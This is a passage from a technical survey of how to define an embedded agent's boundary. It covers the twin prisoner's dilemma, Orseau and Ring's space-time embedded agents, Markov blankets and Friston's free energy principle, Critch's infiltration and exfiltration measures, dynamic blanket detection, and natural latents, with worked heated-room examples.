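| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.12 bits |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.28 bits |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1 bit |

With these payoffs, the agent should cooperate if α is above one half, whatever the share of cooperators in the population. The rows have the same rules and rewards and differ only in the assumed link between the two policies.

Agents that start out more doubtful can still end up cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues consider identical agents that play repeatedly and care only about the current round. Suppose α is 0.2, and that 50% of the population would defect in the first round, 30% in both of the first two rounds and 20% in all of the first three. Both agents defect at first, and each matching move is evidence that they are copies. The probability they assign to being copies rises to 0.33 after one round, 0.45 after two and 0.56 after three, and they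 cooperate from the fourth round on. But if at least a quarter of the population would defect forever, the evidence never becomes strong enough, and the agents defect forever too.

The causal theorist replies that the other player's move does not depend on this one, so defecting gains 1 in either case. For exact copies this reply seems weak, because the outcomes in which only one player defects can never occur. For opponents who are merely similar, a lot depends on how high α should be. Meulemans and colleagues appeal to simplicity, on the grounds that a universe with two identical agents has roughly half the description length of one with two different agents of similar complexity. That favours a high α, but description lengths depend on the programming language, as they did for AIXI.

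In a Nash equilibrium, an agent that considers a different action assumes that everyone else's policy stays the same. Meulemans and colleagues define an embedded equilibrium, in which the other policies may change with it. A distribution over permitted universes determines what an agent should expect after an action it never takes. Nature or a designer supplies this distribution, and all the agents know it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, if the distribution contains only universes where the twins act alike, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium, though it is never a Nash equilibrium. The definition therefore takes the link between the agents as given rather than deriving it.

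Meulemans and colleagues also define a subjective version, which requires only that each agent respond optimally to its own beliefs and that play never contradict them. Their embedded agents converge approximately to this version if the grain of truth condition holds and they believe that no action is impossible. In the general setting, where agents may not know the rewards in advance, the definition rules out very little, because any deterministic policies form a subjective equilibrium under some set of beliefs. This is true of decoupled agents as well. For example, an agent might believe that any change in its behaviour would be catastrophic, so it never changes and never learns that it is wrong.

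In that general setting, a decoupled agent can even learn to cooperate with its twin, because it can consider the hypothesis that its environment copies its actions. If this hypothesis has a high enough prior weight, the agent comes to cooperate because it thinks its cooperation causes its twin's. Meulemans and colleagues object that the hypothesis is wrong about the causes and looks contrived, whereas identical agents are a simple idea. Their objection to the agent's beliefs is reasonable, but an observer who saw only the moves could not tell whether the agent was decoupled.

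### Which assumptions remain

All four agents keep AIXI's interface, and none of the theories determines which part of the world is the agent. A universe in Meulemans and colleagues' sense contains the agent's behaviour, but it does not specify whether the controller or the whole thermostat is behaving.

| Agent | Placement | Interface | Independence | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | assumed | assumed | dropped | assumed |
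| Reflective AIXI | assumed | assumed | assumed | assumed |
| Self-AIXI | assumed | assumed | assumed | partly relaxed |
| Embedded universal agents | assumed | assumed | dropped | partly relaxed in some versions |

The persistence column is the least obvious. A joint hypothesis can describe a heater that melts the controller, after which the actions are nonsense. Joint AIXI still plans as if it will choose the best action at every later step, as does the version of Meulemans and colleagues' agent with an unlimited planning horizon. Self-AIXI and the embedded agents with short planning horizons use forecasts of their own later behaviour, so they can in principle foresee acting badly after some percept. The proofs for these agents still concern an agent that keeps applying the same decision rule for ever.

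### An agent without an interface

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the interface as well, in two stages. A space-embedded agent keeps its code and memory where the environment can change them. At each step it proposes its next policy, and the environment returns the policy it will actually have, which may be different. A separate machine still runs the code. In the second stage, the environment also computes the agent, so a space-time-embedded agent needs no separate machine and is a string of bits on one of the environment's working tapes.

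Let π₁ be the agent's initial program and πₜ the contents of its part of the tape at step t. The environment's laws, written ρ, give the probability of each new state. A utility function u scores the sequence of states so far, and γₜ is the weight on step t. The value of a sequence is then

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over all possible πₜ

The best agent is the initial program with the highest value among programs no longer than a chosen number of bits. The formula contains no actions or percepts, and it has no max over later choices because the agent makes none. In the heated room, π₁ would be the bits first written into the controller's memory. Everything after that, including whether the heater melts the memory, follows from ρ.

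Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 as long as a pattern in it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial square might have to detect and avoid them. The heart can also drift away from the original cells. Orseau and Ring note that the boundary between agent and environment may soon blur or disappear. They leave open where the boundary is and what makes something the same agent over time.

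This model drops the interface and persistence. Placement remains only at the start, when someone decides which bits count as the initial program. Some independence also remains at that point, because the formula compares initial programs while holding ρ fixed. Orseau and Ring observe that the programmers who make this choice are part of the environment, but the formula does not represent their choice.

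Wyeth and Hutter grant that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but it makes "so few assumptions" that they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence. This objection seems fair, because the formula defines the best initial program without showing how such a program would learn or decide. Which program is best also depends on ρ, and Orseau and Ring say we know far too little about ρ. Orseau and Ring also point out that an environment that can read an agent's code can give that agent no reward and every other agent full reward, so no agent can do as well as all the others in every environment.

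## Deriving the boundary from statistical separation: Markov blankets and Critch's boundaries

Orseau and Ring's agent begins as a string of bits on one of the environment's tapes, and their model provides no way to identify it once the bits start to change. A statistical test might provide one. The inside of a cell and the fluid around it affect each other only through the membrane, so someone who knew everything about the membrane would learn nothing more about the inside by studying the fluid. If something similar separates every agent from its surroundings, a theorist could find agents by looking for this kind of conditional independence.

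### Markov blankets in a five-node network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of how variables depend on one another. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from a "parent" to a "child" when the child's probabilities depend directly on the parent's value. The arrows never form a loop. The heated room at one moment can be drawn as a network of five nodes: the room's temperature R, the sensor's reading S, the stored value C, the heater H, and the mains supply M, which the heater also needs.

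R → S → C → H ← M

The Markov blanket of a node is the smallest set of other nodes that makes it conditionally independent of everything else in the network. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988. The blanket consists of the node's parents, its children, and its children's other parents. The stored value's blanket is the reading, the heater and the mains supply, so only the room's temperature lies outside it.

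The mains supply belongs in the controller's Markov blanket even though it has no effect on the controller. Suppose the reading is "cold", the controller stores readings correctly 90% of the time, and the supply works 80% of the time. The heater is off. Either the controller stored "warm" by mistake or the power has failed, and the probability of a mistake is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.36. Learning that the supply works raises this to 1, and learning that it has failed lowers it to 0.1. Once we know what the heater is doing, we can infer more about the controller from the state of the supply, so the blanket has to contain both the heater and the supply.

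Statisticians use Markov blankets to reduce computation. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues give an example with 18 hidden variables in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. A standard approximation would estimate one variable by averaging over the other 17, but its blanket has only six nodes, and averaging over those is enough. Using this shortcut doesn't require believing that the six nodes form a layer around anything.

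### Friston's living systems

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave blankets a much larger role. In Friston's account, a living system has internal states, such as brain activity, and everything outside the system is external. Sensory and active states form the blanket between internal and external states. External states influence sensory states, which influence internal states, which influence active states, which influence external states again. Internal states don't directly influence sensory states, and external states don't directly influence active ones. In the heated room, the stored value would be internal, the reading sensory, the switch active and the room external.

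Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, write the general pattern as three equations for rates of change, with s for the external states, b for the blanket and z for the internal states:

ds/dt = f(s, b) + noise

db/dt = g(s, b, z) + noise

dz/dt = h(b, z) + noise

The external states do not appear in the equation for z, and the internal states do not appear in the equation for s. So if each blanket variable responds to only one side, as sensory and active states do, someone who knew the blanket's whole path through time could treat the inside and the outside as two separate systems that receive the same signal. But the middle equation also permits a blanket variable that responds to both sides. Knowing that variable's path could link the inside to the outside, for the same reason that knowing the heater's state linked the controller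 to the mains.

Knowing the blanket's state at a single instant is usually not enough to make the inside and outside independent. If the heater ran an hour ago, the room may still be warm and the controller may still have a record that the heater ran, so the room and controller remain correlated even though the switch is now off. Much of the earlier work looked for blankets in a system's long-run distribution of states at a single moment, but Beck and Ramstead point out that systems obeying these equations generally don't have such blankets.

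Friston's free energy principle adds an account of what the internal and active states do. They behave as if they were minimising a quantity called variational free energy. If y is an observation, x a hidden state of the world, p(x, y) the system's model and q(x) its current beliefs, then

F = Σ q(x) · log₂( q(x) / p(x, y) ), summed over all x

Free energy equals the surprise of the observation, −log₂ p(y), plus a penalty that grows as q departs from the correct Bayesian beliefs. Take a model in which the room is equally likely to be warm or cold and the sensor is right 90% of the time. A reading of "cold" has probability one half, so its surprise is 1 bit. A system that responds by believing "90% cold" has a free energy of 1 bit, and one that stays at 50% has about 1.74 bits. In Friston's account, perception lowers the penalty by improving beliefs. Action can lower the surprise itself. If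 warm readings are very likely under the model, turning on the heater lowers surprise by producing warm readings.

Friston's best-known demonstration is a simulated "primordial soup" from a 2013 paper, *Life as we know it*. Particles move through a viscous fluid under short-range forces, some Newtonian and some electrochemical, and a third of the particles cannot exert electrochemical forces on the others. The particles eventually gather into a blob. Friston then recorded which particles affected which electrochemically, took the eight most densely connected ones as the internal states, and identified their parents, children and co-parents. The sensory and active particles formed a layer around the internal eight, much like a cell membrane.

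### A map mistaken for a border

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that much of this membrane came from choices Friston made. He fixed the number of internal particles in advance. He counted electrochemical influences but left out Newtonian ones, without giving a reason. Since the forces act only over short distances, the particles that influence the eight internal particles had to be their neighbours.

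They also complain more broadly that Friston and his followers treat part of a model as part of the system it describes. They call the original tool a Pearl blanket, which is a feature of somebody's model, to distinguish it from a Friston blanket, which is supposed to be a feature of the organism. They think the literature shifts from one to the other. They quote a paper by Allen and Friston, which says on one page that a system's boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket" and on the next that the boundary is "known technically as a Markov blanket" and that the system would dissipate without it.

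The knee-jerk reflex shows why the slide matters. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can each make neurons in the spine fire, which makes the leg kick. If the brain's command is the internal state, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is a co-parent, so the hammer becomes part of the patient's blanket. Making the spinal neurons internal doesn't help, because the kick is then the child and anyone else who moves the leg becomes a co-parent. We can't use the statistics to tell a cause that belongs to the agent from an outside cause with the same effect.

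The blanket also moves when the modeller adds detail. The hammer actually strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. A network with these steps has a blanket closer to the neurons, and a still finer network would place it at the chemicals in the last synapse. The data limit how fine the network can be, because brain scans that average over many neurons cannot support a model with a node for each. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that Friston's followers must either keep to the statistical tool, which cannot settle where an organism ends, or add assumptions about real borders, which would then determine the boundary.

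The best reply is to accept that the blanket is part of a model. Ramstead (2021) argues in *The empire strikes back* that the free energy principle is physics, and that one can use a physical theory without believing that its constructs literally exist. On this view, a blanket is a hypothesis about where a system ends, and scientists can test it against rivals by comparing how well each model accounts for the data. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) describe the principle in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* as a theory of "inferences of inferences", in which a scientist models a system as something that models its own surroundings. If the theory is explicitly about models, scientists who use it are not mistaking a model for the system itself.

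Ramstead also denies that there are two kinds of blanket. He compares them to the number 1, which is the same object among the whole numbers and the real numbers but has different properties in each. The comparison seems to help his critics, because a result proved in one setting may be false in the other. For example, 1 has a next number among the whole numbers but not among the reals. Bruineberg and colleagues make the same objection to using the credibility of Pearl's blankets to support Friston's.

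The appeal to testing is stronger, because it allows a boundary to be better or worse supported even if no experiment proves it real. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, similarly prefer a continuum between useful fiction and real border to a sharp division. But on this view, we can't read the agent's boundary directly from the world, because the tests compare boundaries within a set of variables that somebody has already picked. The evidence may also support several boundaries at once, and Friston (2022), in *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors*, includes whether any blanket is privileged in his list of questions raised by the critique.

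### Critch's approximate directed Markov blanket

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* adapts the idea for alignment, using Pearl's methods instead of Friston's physics. Critch defines a living system by four conditions. First, it is part of the world. Second, it has an inside, the "viscera", and a boundary that approximately separates the viscera from everything else. Third, the boundary has active features, which carry influence outward, and passive features, which carry it inward. Fourth, the boundary and viscera together make decisions that keep all four conditions true.

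Critch models the world as a Markov chain, so the probabilities for its next state depend only on its present state. At each time t, the complete state consists of the viscera V, the active boundary A, the passive boundary P and the environment E. Together these four components describe every detail of the world without overlap, though they need not be separate regions of space. A probability distribution φ covers all possible histories. Critch acknowledges that a single sequence of time steps ignores relativity and quantum mechanics, but doubts that this makes the concept useless.

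Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leaks. Infiltration is the information that the environment carries about the system's next state, beyond what the system's own present state and its perceptions already give. Exfiltration is the mirror image:

Infil(φ) = Agg over t of I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfil(φ) = Agg over t of I( (Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁) ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

"Agg" stands for a way of combining the values from each time step, such as an average or a maximum. The choice matters for containment. An AI system that leaks 1,000 bits in one step out of a million has an average exfiltration of 0.001 bits per step, but a maximum of 1,000.

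When both quantities are zero, the boundary is perfect. When they are small, Critch calls it an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because influence passes inward through P and outward through A. Looking one step ahead also solves the problem of the heater that ran an hour ago. The controller's record of that run is part of V, which the infiltration formula conditions on, so the old correlation does not count as a new leak.

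### Infiltration in the heated room

Let V be the controller's stored value, A the switch, P the sensor's reading and E the room. The room is equally likely to be warm or cold, whatever V and A are, and the reading is correct with probability 0.9. At the next step, the switch copies the old stored value. The controller copies the reading with probability 0.9; otherwise, the room's heat gets into the circuit and sets the stored value directly. How much information leaks in at this step?

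The next switch position is a copy of V, which the formula takes as given, so the room gives no further information about it. The next stored value, V′, depends only on the reading and the room. The infiltration is therefore I(V′; E | P). Warm and cold are symmetrical, so we only need to work out the case where the reading is "cold". The room is then cold with probability 0.9 and warm with probability 0.1.

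If the room is cold, the copy and the leak both give "cold", so V′ is certain to be "cold". If the room is warm, V′ is "cold" with probability 0.9 and "warm" with probability 0.1. If we don't know the room's temperature, the probability that V′ is "warm" is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each row below compares the probability of V′ when we know the temperature with its probability when we don't.

| Room | Next stored value | Joint probability | log₂ of the ratio | Contribution in bits |
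|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | cold | 0.90 | log₂(1 / 0.99) = 0.0145 | 0.0130 |
| warm | cold | 0.09 | log₂(0.9 / 0.99) = −0.1375 | −0.0124 |
| warm | warm | 0.01 | log₂(0.1 / 0.01) = 3.3219 | 0.0332 |

The contributions add up to about 0.034 bits. Almost all of this total comes from the last row, where the stored value contradicts the reading. This happens once in a hundred steps, and when it does, the room must be warm. Without the leak, V′ is a copy of P, the ratio is always 1, and the infiltration is zero.

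The exfiltration at this step is zero as long as the stored value can affect the room only through the switch, which takes another step. If the controller's circuits give off a little heat that depends on the stored value and warms the room, that heat counts as exfiltration unless the modeller includes it in A.

The size of a leak in bits depends on the sensor as well as the physical fault. If the same faulty circuit is paired with a sensor that guesses at random, the infiltration rises to about 0.052 bits, because the reading no longer gives any information about the room. With a perfect sensor, the infiltration falls to zero. Heat still gets into the circuit one time in ten, but it gives the controller no information beyond what is already in the reading. The measure thus depends on φ, the distribution of situations the system encounters, and a boundary that scores well in calm conditions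 may fail in unusual ones. This is a serious weakness for a safety analysis, because the unusual conditions are often the ones that matter.

A modeller could also remove the leak by taking a variable that records whatever the heat does to the circuit and putting it into P. The variable then counts as a second sensor, and the infiltration is zero again. Critch's formulas score a division of the world that the modeller has to propose. Treating the whole world as viscera also gives a perfect score, so low leakage cannot be the only test.

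### A rule that has to keep describing the system

The last of Critch's four conditions gives another measure, the "description error", which is how badly a decision rule r predicts what the system does. The rule takes the present viscera, active boundary and passive boundary, but not the environment, and gives probabilities for the next viscera and active boundary. One way Critch suggests to measure the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits of surprise from using the rule's probabilities instead of the true ones.

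With this choice, the best possible rule for a given step has a description error, averaged over φ, exactly equal to the infiltration at that step. Under the best rule for the leaky controller, the next stored value matches the reading with probability 0.99 and the switch copies the old stored value. This rule's error is 0.034 bits, the same as the infiltration, and no rule can have a lower error unless it also depends on the room.

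Critch then asks for a rule that keeps the error small over a whole stretch of time. For this, the boundary must hold and the system's actions must not make the rule inaccurate later. Suppose the heater melts the controller, whose memory is now stuck on "warm" while the readings are still cold half the time. The old rule gave a "warm" memory a probability of only 0.01 after each "cold" reading, so its average error rises from 0.034 bits to about 3.3, and it no longer describes the system well. A theorist can therefore measure persistence, which AIXI's formula assumes.

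A matching "situation rule" for the other side predicts the next environment and passive boundary without using the viscera. It works well when exfiltration is low and the surroundings remain hospitable. Critch suggests this could define a living system's niche. The organism survives as long as its behaviour and its surroundings keep the two rules roughly valid.

The rule could describe a system with little error even if the system chooses badly, provided it does so predictably and survives. Read literally, the conditions may even admit a stone, since "stay as you are" predicts a stone very well for a very long time. Critch avoids the word "agent" because, he says, living systems are often not very agentic. That is a reasonable choice for a theory of what to protect, but it means the definition covers things that last, only some of which are agents.

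A good blanket also does not establish that systems are independent of each other. Critch's formulas cover only the influence of states on each other from one step to the next, so thermostats from the same production line can each have zero infiltration and still be evidence about each other's policies.

Critch wants the definition for ethical as well as technical reasons. Humanity is a living system in this sense, and an aligned AI would respect its boundary. Some crossings are compatible with respect. For example, two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, may open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule working, and that rule leads Bailey to open its membrane, information crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Critch conjectures that such respect tends to emerge as a norm wherever living systems meet, because they can recognise boundaries without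 sharing one another's tastes. He expects there is a theorem to prove here, but labels the idea speculation.

### Why Critch rejects free-energy minimisation

Friston's four kinds of state correspond closely to V, A, P and E. Critch finds the similarity encouraging but thinks it is a mistake to assume that living things minimise free energy, mainly because they are more likely to exist because they tend to keep functioning as decision-makers than because they tend to avoid observations that their world models make unlikely. Critch also thinks many living things are better described as satisficers, which settle for a good enough result, than as optimisers.

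Both points are plausible as claims about organisms, but they may miss some versions of Friston's theory. Beck and Ramstead, who work in that tradition, say that "things minimize surprise" is treated in its literature as a tautology, part of the definition of a thing. Evidence that a bacterium does not reach the minimum cannot refute this definition, though it can count against using it. Critch's alternative has the advantage of leaving the decision rule open, so a theorist can try an optimiser, a satisficer or a neural network and see which describes the system best.

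Critch's remaining objection is that assuming minimisation overlooks bargains in which organisms save energy and spend it on other goals. This objection seems weaker, because the free energy in Friston's principle is named only by analogy with free energy in physics. It measures how well beliefs fit observations, so an animal can lower it while burning a great deal of food.

### Finding blankets that move

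Most writers on the free energy principle assume that a Markov blanket exists and say where it is. Beck and Ramstead try to find the blanket from data and allow it to move. A blanket made of fixed components seems unable to follow something that travels or replaces its parts, such as a flame, which critics had often cited as a counterexample.

The search is hard because every particle has a blanket at every instant, and the number of candidates grows very rapidly with the number of parts. A common remedy is to require an object and its blanket to keep the same parts over time. Beck and Ramstead find this too strict, because it excludes a flame moving along a fuse, and too loose, because it allows any arbitrary stretch of the fuse to count as an object. They add that the best way to divide a system is the one that gives the simplest account of how the whole system behaves.

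Their model has two levels. At the upper level, separate small sets of numbers summarise the environment, the boundary and the interior. Each set changes by a linear rule with random noise, and the environment and interior never influence each other directly. At the lower level, every particle or measuring point has a label at each moment, either "environment", "boundary" or "interior", and its measurements depend only on the summary for that label. Labels can change, so matter can flow through an object, but a label can't change from "interior" to "environment" without first becoming "boundary". Each label can also cover several "roles" with different behaviour, so burnt and unburnt fuse can both count as environment.

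The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels from the summaries and the summaries from the labels, and then adjusts the model's parameters. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the run with the lowest free energy. This free energy is a property of the scientist's model of the data, and the object need not minimise anything, so Critch's objections to free-energy minimisation don't apply to the algorithm.

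They tested it on four simulations. The simplest was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in at one end sends another out at the far end. An older method that looks for a fixed blanket found one object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. The new algorithm usually made the moving balls the object and the resting balls the environment. Balls became boundary only for an instant as they collided, so most of the time there was no boundary ball. In the next most common solution, the resting balls were the boundary, and a swinging ball was environment when it was on one side of them and object when it was on the other.

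For the burning fuse, the data were temperature, fuel and oxygen supply at 200 points and 800 moments, for 200 different flames. The algorithm labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary, and these labels moved along the fuse with the flame. In one run the flame went out, and the algorithm stopped labelling anything as the object at about the same time. This is good evidence that a blanket does not have to consist of fixed matter. Some runs instead labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but these scored worse.

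The other two results are harder to interpret. The Lorenz attractor is a chaotic system in which a single point circles one region, then crosses to another. The algorithm labelled the point "object" in one region, "environment" in the other and "boundary" in between, so the labels mark phases of behaviour rather than parts of the world. In an artificial-life simulation, a random mix of particles formed a cell-like body with a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects, and the algorithm used five. It gave different labels to the early, simple membrane and the later, more complex one, and also to the loose nucleus and the tight one. To follow a single agent as it grows or learns, one would need some further way to connect these stages.

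Beck and Ramstead say that their approach removes the need for arbitrary boundaries drawn by the user. The user no longer has to draw the line by hand, which is an advance on the primordial soup simulation, but still decides what to measure, how many objects to allow and how many numbers should summarise each object. Beck and Ramstead also judge the results partly by whether the divisions match human intuition, and they claim no metaphysical significance for the labels.

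The algorithm also has technical limits. Because its upper-level rules are linear, it treats every nonlinear effect as noise. In the general theory, the boundary should govern how the labels change, but here they change independently of the summaries, so without new data they soon drift towards random guesses. Beck and Ramstead therefore warn against relying on this version for prediction. It would be of little use for forecasting whether an AI system's boundary will hold under conditions not yet observed.

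## Finding the agent's variables first: abstraction and the problem of moving agents

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm can follow a flame along a fuse because its labels can change from moment to moment. A Markov blanket in the original sense is a fixed set of variables, which is a problem for anything that moves. In 2023 Abram Demski published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that blankets therefore cannot be the boundaries of agents. Demski later retracted it, but only because a blanket can also consist of new variables computed from the original ones. That leaves the question of which computed variables to use.

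### A walker on five cells

Suppose a walker stands in the middle of a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. It smells food, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and walks towards it at one cell per step. It is in cell 2 or 4 after one step, and in cell 1 or 5 after two. A physicist's model of this world might have one variable for the contents of each cell at each step. To draw a blanket around the walker, we have to decide which of these variables are inside it.

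| Variables inside at step 1 | Food on the left | Food on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | the walker | empty air, with the walker outside |
| Cell 4 | empty air, with the walker outside | the walker |
| Cells 2 and 4 | the walker and some empty air | the walker and some empty air |

None of these sets contains the walker and nothing else in both cases. We can't choose the set after seeing which way the walker goes, because conditional independence is a property of the probabilities before anyone learns the values. Once we know every value, no variable gives any further information about another, so any set would count as a blanket. If the walker always went left, we could circle cell 3, then cell 2, then cell 1. The difficulty arises when the path depends on what the agent meets, as it does for almost everything we would call an agent. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from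 Abram Demski* gives an earlier version of the argument, using a grasshopper that might hop in either of two directions.

A modeller could instead give the walker its own node, which describes the walker's state wherever it is. Drawing a blanket around that node would be easy. But Demski pointed out that anyone who can build such a model has already identified the agent and no longer needs a blanket to find it.

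Researchers in artificial life had met a similar problem in the Game of Life, where a small pattern called a "glider" moves across the grid into new cells. Biehl's thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls this movement "degree of freedom traversal". *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) represents an entity as a list of specific values for particular cells at particular times. The walker that goes left and the walker that goes right are then different patterns, and both can belong to the set of entities.

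A pattern of this kind is already complete, so it has no freedom left to act. Biehl and Polani therefore define action by comparison. An entity acts at a given step if another entity could have occupied the same cells in the same surroundings and then been different at the next step. While the food is in place, the two walkers have different surroundings, so comparing them does not reveal an action. If someone removes the food after the walker has smelled it, and nothing else outside the walker records where the food was, turning left and turning right both count as actions. Biehl and Polani call these "extent actions" because the two walkers end up in different cells, unlike "value actions", which change only the contents of the same cells.

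This handles movement well, but it does not find the agent, because the theorist chooses the set of entities before applying the definitions. Biehl and Polani call this "a largely independent choice". They also rely on it to exclude purely random events, which would otherwise count as actions.

### Wentworth's reply and the retraction

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who studies abstraction, replied that Eisenstat's argument applied only to blankets made from a model's original nodes. Conditional independence is defined for any random variable, and a random variable can be any quantity that the state of the world determines. "The smell at the walker's cell" is such a quantity, although computing it may require looking at all five cells. Demski gave the example of skin temperature, which has a value wherever the skin is. He accepted the reply and marked the original argument as no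 longer endorsed.

Two problems remained. Wentworth raised the first, that if we know which computed quantity forms the blanket, we seem to already know where the agent is. Demski disagreed, because someone can know that skin temperature and the light on the skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. That is true, but someone still has to supply a rule for recognising skin. The second problem was how to handle things that move. In a comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Wentworth still considered blankets the right building block but had no full answer to this.

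The other problem is that computed variables don't automatically have causal arrows between them, as the variables in the cell-by-cell model do. An interface needs a causal direction because it separates observations from actions. For example, the smell at the walker's cell gets stronger if someone moves the food towards the walker, or the walker towards the food. The walker and the food end up in different places depending on which was moved, so "what happens if the smell gets stronger?" has no single answer. One possible fix is to allow only computed variables for which a change has the same consequences however someone brings it about. Demski thought that Critch's account in particular would need something like this, because it distinguishes inputs from outputs.

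### Natural latents

Wentworth's research programme might supply the missing rule. Its aim is to identify summaries of the world that very different observers would all arrive at. If "the walker" is such a summary, nobody has to hand-write a rule for recognising walkers.

A latent variable is a quantity that an observer doesn't see directly but uses to explain what it does see. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent Λ natural for two observables X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions, exactly or approximately:

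Mediation: I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≈ 0

Redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

Mediation means that the two observables are independent given Λ. Redundancy means that either observable alone is enough to work out Λ. H(Λ | X) is the conditional entropy, the average number of bits still missing about Λ for someone who knows X. Wentworth and Lorell write the conditions as diagrams, and *A visual guide to natural latents* explains the equivalent version in terms of mutual information. Their standard example is a gas in equilibrium. A good measurement of any small chunk gives the temperature of the whole gas, and once we know the temperature, the detailed motion in one chunk gives us almost no information about the motion in a distant one.

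In the heated room, suppose two opposite walls each have three sensors, and each sensor is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others. X₁ is the set of readings from one wall, X₂ is the set from the other, and Λ is whether the room is warm or cold. Mediation holds exactly, because the sensors' errors are independent. Redundancy holds only roughly, because one wall's readings leave some uncertainty about Λ. The three readings on a wall all agree 73% of the time, which leaves about 0.015 bits of uncertainty. The other 27% of the time they split two to one, which leaves 0.47 bits. The average is 0.14 bits.

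### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of the same world. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two models give the same probabilities for X₁ and X₂, that Alice and Bob divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and that each observer's latent satisfies mediation. Otherwise the models can be completely different. The theorem is that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they contain the same information.

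The "only if" part has a short proof. Bob can use all the left wall's readings as his latent, because once they are known, the right wall's readings add no information about them. Alice's latent must then be a function of the left wall's readings. Bob can use the right wall's readings instead, so Alice's latent must be a function of those too, which is the redundancy condition.

For the "if" part, any information that appears on both walls has to pass through Bob's latent, since nothing else connects them. With approximate conditions, the bound is

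H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ_Bob) + H(Λ_Alice | X₁) + H(Λ_Alice | X₂)

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof in this language. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly, the first term on the right is zero. The table shows what the theorem then guarantees about Alice's "warm or cold".

| Sensors on each wall | Bits missing about the room, given one wall | Most that can be missing, given Bob's latent |
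|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The guarantee is almost useless with one sensor on each wall, because someone who knew nothing would be missing only 1 bit. But with five per wall, Bob's latent must contain nearly everything Alice means by "warm or cold", even if Bob has never thought in those terms.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed with certainty from each observable and the observables are independent given that quantity. Many pairs of observables share information in other ways and don't have even an approximate natural latent.

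### A weaker condition and a later proof

A weaker kind of redundancy requires only that someone who knows one observable learns nothing more about Λ from the other. A summary consisting of "warm or cold" plus an unrelated coin toss can pass this test, although neither wall reveals the result of the toss. Wentworth and Lorell call latents of this kind "stochastic" and those defined above "deterministic". Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, but they give a less satisfying guarantee of agreement. It would therefore be useful to know that a deterministic latent exists wherever a stochastic one does.

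Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in it. In August 2026, Lorell presented a new proof in *Redux*, developed with language models and checked in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. The new proof shows that the best deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one.

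The size of this constant matters. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, the original bound allows a deterministic error of 1.77 bits, which makes the bound useless for a summary such as "warm or cold". In the discussion that followed, other researchers reduced the constant to 96, which lowers the bound in this example to about 0.1 bits. They also extended the result to more than two observables and found that the constant for two observables cannot be lower than about 1.95.

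### A summary that follows the walker

We can now look for natural latents in the row of five cells. Suppose the walker is equally likely to be red or blue, and that specks of dust appear and vanish at random in the other cells. Let X₁ be a picture of the whole row after one step, and X₂ a picture after two. Either picture shows the walker's colour and the direction it took. Given those two facts, only the dust can still vary, and the dust in one picture is unrelated to the dust in the other. The colour and direction together are therefore an exact natural latent of 2 bits. Nobody told the observers which cell to watch, so this is progress on locating the agent.

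But the result depends on how we divide the observations. Suppose instead that X₁ is everything that happens in cells 1 and 2 over both steps, and X₂ is everything that happens in cells 4 and 5. We can tell which way the walker went from either end of the row, but we can tell its colour from only one. The natural latent is now the direction alone, so it omits colour, the walker's most obvious permanent property. The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have agreed on a division, and it doesn't determine which one they should use.

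Even with the better division, the summary doesn't yet describe the walker. It has four possible values, and the theorem identifies them only up to relabelling. Neither condition separates the colour, which belongs to the walker, from the direction it moved. Both conditions also stay the same if we swap X₁ and X₂, so they can't supply the causal direction that an interface needs.

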